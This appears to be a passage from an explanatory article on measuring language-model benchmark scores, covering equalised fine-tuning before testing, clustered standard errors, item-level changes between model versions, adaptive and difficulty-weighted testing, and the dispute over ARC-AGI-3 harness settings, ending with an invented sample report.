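where r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which a model starts to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they trained every model on the same extra data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models often rose from chance accuracy to far above it, while newer ones gained little. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places.

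There is good evidence that newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the question format. In cloze form, they had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote ARC and HellaSwag as lettered questions, newer models had an advantage about as large as on the lettered version of MMLU. Memorisation can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both forms. The extra training may help partly by correcting a preference for one letter, which is common in small models.

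The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 maths problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the form of the test. If newer models did better because their developers had trained them on more maths, they really were better at maths, and giving all the models equal training would erase a real difference between them.

### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method and tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all. They gave each copy five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions before running the test.

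They then used Kendall's τ to compare how different benchmarks rank the models. τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, which has open-ended questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

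The extra training also increased the share of variation in scores that a single underlying dimension accounted for, from 70% to 86% overall and from 74% to 93% for Qwen models alone. This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks about models. It also helps explain why a single ability can predict so many results even though some items favour particular model families.

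Fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement, for example by making the models behave alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on text written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so those rankings seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

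The main objection is that the method measures a model's potential rather than the model people use. If a chatbot handles lettered questions badly, its users gain nothing from knowing that a fine-tuned copy would do better. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend the method for choosing a model to adapt, alongside ordinary testing. The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some commercial developers don't readily offer.

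The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, also inflates the agreement between benchmarks, just as it would raise a reliability coefficient. Benchmarks would probably agree much less on half a dozen leading models of similar strength, even after the same preparation. Equal preparation does not remove every kind of unequal exposure either. A model that has memorised some of the test items may still remember them after fine-tuning and so keep at least part of its advantage.

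## What to report beside a single score

Testers can't remove every difference described so far, and most readers will still see one number per model. But testers can publish enough information beside that number for readers to judge how far to trust it. The easiest thing to add is a realistic margin of error.

### How many independent questions a benchmark holds

The usual standard error of an accuracy p on N items is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 1.6 points for 50% accuracy on 1,000 items. This formula applies when the items are independent, but if a benchmark asks ten questions about each of 100 passages, a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions.

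Survey researchers have a standard correction for this. If each group has m items, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same group, then

effective number of items = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose two models each get 50% on these 1,000 items:

| | Correlation within groups | Effective number of items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.3 | 270 | 3.0 points |
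| Second model | 0.05 | 690 | 1.9 points |
| Usual formula | 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

The benchmark effectively has more than twice as many independent questions for the second model as for the first. The standard error describes how much a score would vary with new passages of the same kind, and rerunning the original items doesn't measure that variation.

Testers can skip the correlation and calculate a clustered standard error directly. For each group, they add up the differences between the item scores and the model's average, then square the sum. They add these squares over all the groups, take the square root and divide by the total number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with 10 questions each, and a model gets every question right on 50 passages and every question wrong on the other 50. Each group's sum is +5 or −5, so the standard error is √(100 × 25) / 1,000, or 5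 points, the same as for 100 unrelated items. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, credits Miller (2024) with introducing clustered standard errors for language model scores.

Most benchmarks don't have such obvious groups. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for groups in models' results on four benchmarks. They shuffled each model's results across the items, which keeps its average but breaks any link between items. On three of the benchmarks, the real results formed much clearer clusters than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes differences in difficulty, which weakens the evidence that items are linked. Unrelated items would form clusters too if some were easy for every model and others were hard.

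When Ailem and colleagues changed the items' weights according to these clusters, some models moved five places in the rankings. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights on three benchmarks and found that a model's score could change by up to 10%. The range was similar for every model, and they took this as a sign that it depends on the benchmark and not on the models. But the similarity follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence against the idea of a model-relative instrument. With weights drawn in this way, a model that answers a proportion p of N items correctly has a score with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/(N + 1)), whether or not its errors are related. With 1,200 items, this is 1.4 points for a model at 50% and 1.2 points for a model at 80%.

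Their more useful finding is that on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, similar notes explaining a model's mistakes on two items predicted that models would do similarly on them. People wrote these notes, and some blamed poor arithmetic. Similarity between the items' own text didn't predict this. A tester who groups items only by topic or wording may therefore miss groups on which models perform similarly, and publish an error estimate that is too small.

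Comparing two models tested on the same items requires a different calculation. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, A passes 60 that B fails, and B passes 40 that A fails. A leads by 2 points. If each model's score has an error of 1.6 points, combining the two gives an error of 2.2 for the lead, but calculating it from the item-by-item differences gives 1.0. If the items come in groups, the differences need the clustered formula too. People outside the testing team need the results for each item to do this calculation.

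### What a steady average can hide

Cacioli ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each on Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and did the same with Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Llama's score rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, and Qwen's from 44.9% to 47.7%. Cacioli then applied an index that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error, treating each question as a patient.

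Cacioli had to leave out more than half of the items because both versions always passed or always failed them. Among the rest, 34% improved and 28% got worse for Llama, compared with 47% and 39% for Qwen.

The Llama percentages are probably too high. They amount to 591 items, but Cacioli elsewhere counts 426. Only about 537 items changed by two or more answers out of ten, and a smaller change could not pass the stated cutoff. The cutoff is also lenient. It uses one margin of error for every item, and that margin is small because most items hardly vary. If both versions had exactly a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their results would still differ by two or more answers about half the time.

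Chance alone can't explain the larger shifts, however. About 300 Llama items moved by at least four answers out of ten, while chance would produce roughly 110 at most. For Qwen, about 470 items moved that far, and the median change among the items that Cacioli classified as changed was nine answers out of ten. A net gain of 1.6 points, or 32 items, can therefore result from much larger gains and losses that mostly cancel out.

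The two families also changed in different subjects. For Llama, more physics items got worse than better, while law, economics and psychology improved. For Qwen, law was the subject that declined. Across the 431 items that Cacioli could compare, the two families' changes had a correlation of only 0.11, although noise in both measurements would lower this figure.

Testing each version once, without random sampling, is a poor way to find these changes. For Llama, it missed 42% of the items that the ten-run method classified as changed. The changes are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for identifying which items a new version will start to fail.

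A steady ranking can also hide changes in scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on paraphrased questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions, and the answer options stayed in the same order. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly.

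The stable rankings aren't surprising, since the models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%. Six of the models had almost identical scores near chance on every benchmark, as if they always picked the same option. Rewording a question would hardly affect their scores.

The paraphrases themselves may cause some of the fall in scores. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, a model chooses how a passage continues, so a paraphrase that already completes the passage could spoil the item. Familiarity with the original wording could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate this from a general weakness with unfamiliar wording.

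### Four remedies and their costs

Testers can change which items a model takes, how much each item counts, or how they present the results. These choices affect how easily readers can compare two models:

| Remedy | Same items for every model? | What a fair comparison also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Items matched to the model's ability | No | Item difficulties that hold for both models |
| Weights based on difficulty | Yes | Item difficulties that hold for both models, and an agreed mix of easy and hard items |
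| Profiles on scales set by a rubric | Not necessarily | The same rubrics, applied in the same way |
| Results by item, format and subject | Yes | The same test conditions |

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, match items to the model, as some computerised exams do for people. They first use the results of 102 open models to estimate each item's difficulty and its sharpness, a. A new model then takes one item at a time. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the unused item with the most information:

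information = a² × p(1 − p)

If an item's discrimination (a) is 1, its information value is 0.25 when the model has an estimated 50% chance of answering correctly, and about 0.05 when that chance is 95%. Selecting the most informative items therefore gives weak models easier items and strong models harder ones. The result is an estimate of ability instead of a percentage.

They tried this on six models at many points during training. To check the rankings, they measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark for the same ability. They also measured how much the results jumped between successive points in training. The table compares their method with earlier methods that use the same number of items (lower is better):

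| Items per benchmark | Rank distance, earlier method | Rank distance, Fluid | Variation, earlier method | Variation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Fluid's ranking advantage is large with 10 items and almost gone with 143, but its results are much steadier throughout. These figures come from models during training, when ability changes a lot, so they may not carry over to finished models that are nearly tied.

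Fluid adapts to a model's ability but gives each item the same difficulty for every model. On a full benchmark, items that are unusually easy for a family can offset those that are unusually hard, but they are much less likely to balance out on a ten-item test. If three of the ten items are 1.1 units easier for one family than estimated, and all ten are equally sharp, that family's estimated ability will be about a third of a unit too high. TailoredBench partly addresses this by using similar models to help choose items, but two models' scores may then be based on different items and different comparison models.

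With weighting, every model is still scored on the same items. Weighting can reverse a ranking, just as counting MMLU's chemistry and law questions equally can, and it makes the score less precise. If a tester gives equal weight to a benchmark's 800 easy items and its 200 hard ones as groups, the score is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted items.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly 25 benchmarks cover the range of difficulty. It places each benchmark's items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculates how far, on average, they would have to move to be evenly spread. The distance is at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks.

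The error in the gap between two models provably can't exceed this distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If that rate is 20 points over the whole scale, a distance of 0.10 can distort the gap by at most 2 points. A model that leads by 3 points under even weighting would then still lead on the original benchmark.

Weighting can't help at difficulties where a benchmark has no items. If a model improves only on problems with difficulties between 0.6 and 0.7, and the benchmark has none, its score won't change however often the tester reruns it. Sun and colleagues therefore rewrote existing items to fill such gaps. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

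Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of item difficulty only as a default for testers who have no particular use in mind. A company whose customers mostly ask easy questions should give easy items more weight. Sun and colleagues also estimate difficulty from a pool of models, 12 for most of the benchmarks, and assume that the estimates apply to every model.

ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, uses written rubrics to rate the difficulty of each item instead. For example, one rubric might rate how much specialist knowledge an item requires, and another how much reasoning. The tester can then report how far up each scale a model gets before it usually fails. These results don't depend on which other models took the test, so they could put different benchmarks on common scales. But the ratings reflect the rubric writer's judgement of what an item demands, so two items with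 the same ratings may still differ greatly in difficulty for a model whose tokeniser handles one of them badly.

Publishing more detailed results does the least harm to comparability. With results for each item, readers can apply their own weights, remove items that turn out to have wrong answers, and calculate clustered standard errors. Breakdowns by subject are less precise than the total, though. On MMLU's 303 chemistry questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 points even if the questions are unrelated. HARMONY gives one number for how evenly a model's accuracy is spread over groups of items, but that number doesn't show which groups the model does badly on, so it is best reported beside the accuracy for each group. For a private benchmark, testers can release item numbers and subjects but withhold the questions, which would otherwise end up in later models' training data.

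### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

Results for each item still don't help much if the reader doesn't know how the model took the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. These are three models' scores:

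| | Provider adapter | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't label Fable's 97.7%, but it is presumably a score with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter but is 11 points behind Fable without it.

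*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the case for the adapter. OpenAI found that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products, so it considers a test that includes them fairer.

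In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage under those conditions. It now reports both results because they measure different things.

Someone choosing a product that uses the adapter's features should look at the adapter score, and someone who wants to know how models perform with the same simple interface should look at the standard one. Neither is the model's true score, because an identical interface can still put one model at a greater disadvantage than another, and a comparison using the adapter includes each developer's memory software.

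The reasoning setting also affects the score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, at six reasoning settings. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A report of "62.7% on the standard set-up" is therefore incomplete unless it adds that the model was on its maximum reasoning setting.

Mixing the set-ups also distorts comparisons over time. In one column of ARC Prize's list, scores rise from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. On the standard set-up alone, they rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake of crediting the software alone. With similar features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must have contributed a lot.

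The set-up also causes model-relative difficulty, in addition to the four factors that Uzunoğlu and colleagues list. Exposure explains part of this effect, because a model may do worse with an interface that was rare in its training. But a model that loses its earlier reasoning also has less information to work with, regardless of its training.

### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to produce and publish, and it is often enough to put models in the right order. Lunardi and colleagues reworded every question and found that rankings stayed fairly stable. When Zheng and Yang removed the half of the items that differed most between families, fewer than 5% of the comparisons between families reversed. If one model leads another by 15 points in school science, the average is probably enough for someone who only needs to know which is better at it.

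Testing a model with five wordings, four option orders and ten runs of each combination would multiply the cost by 200. Reporting more scores also gives developers more chances to choose a flattering one. If two equally good models are scored in 20 subjects, each will lead in about ten, and both developers can advertise the subjects where their model won. An average that the tester chose in advance is harder to manipulate this way.

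These are good reasons to keep the average as the headline figure, but they are much weaker when models are a point or two apart, or when a reader takes a score of 80% to mean that a model has an 80% chance of answering a customer's question correctly.

### A short report for one model

This invented report covers a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten questions on each of 100 passages:

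| | Result |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Written answers with reasoning, at most 4,000 tokens, no tools |
| Accuracy | 71.0%, with a clustered standard error of 2.4 points |
| Four repeat runs | 70.3% to 71.6% |
| Subjects | Science 78% (400 items), history 71% (300), law 62% (300) |
| Options in reverse order | 70.1% |
| Paraphrased questions | 66.5% |
| Previous version | 69.5%, with 90 items newly right and 75 newly wrong |
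| Overlap with training data | Unknown |
| Results for each item | Public |

With new passages of the same kind, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 66% to 76%, although the repeat runs make it look accurate to within a point. The 1.5-point gain over the previous version has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, so the new version may be no better. The paraphrases are worth checking, because the 4.5-point drop could come from either the model or the rewritten questions.

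The 16-point gap between science and law is harder to explain by chance. Its standard error is about 6 points if the questions in each subject are as closely related as those in the whole test. A law firm should therefore pay more attention to the 62% than to the 71%, while allowing for an error of about 9 points in either direction.
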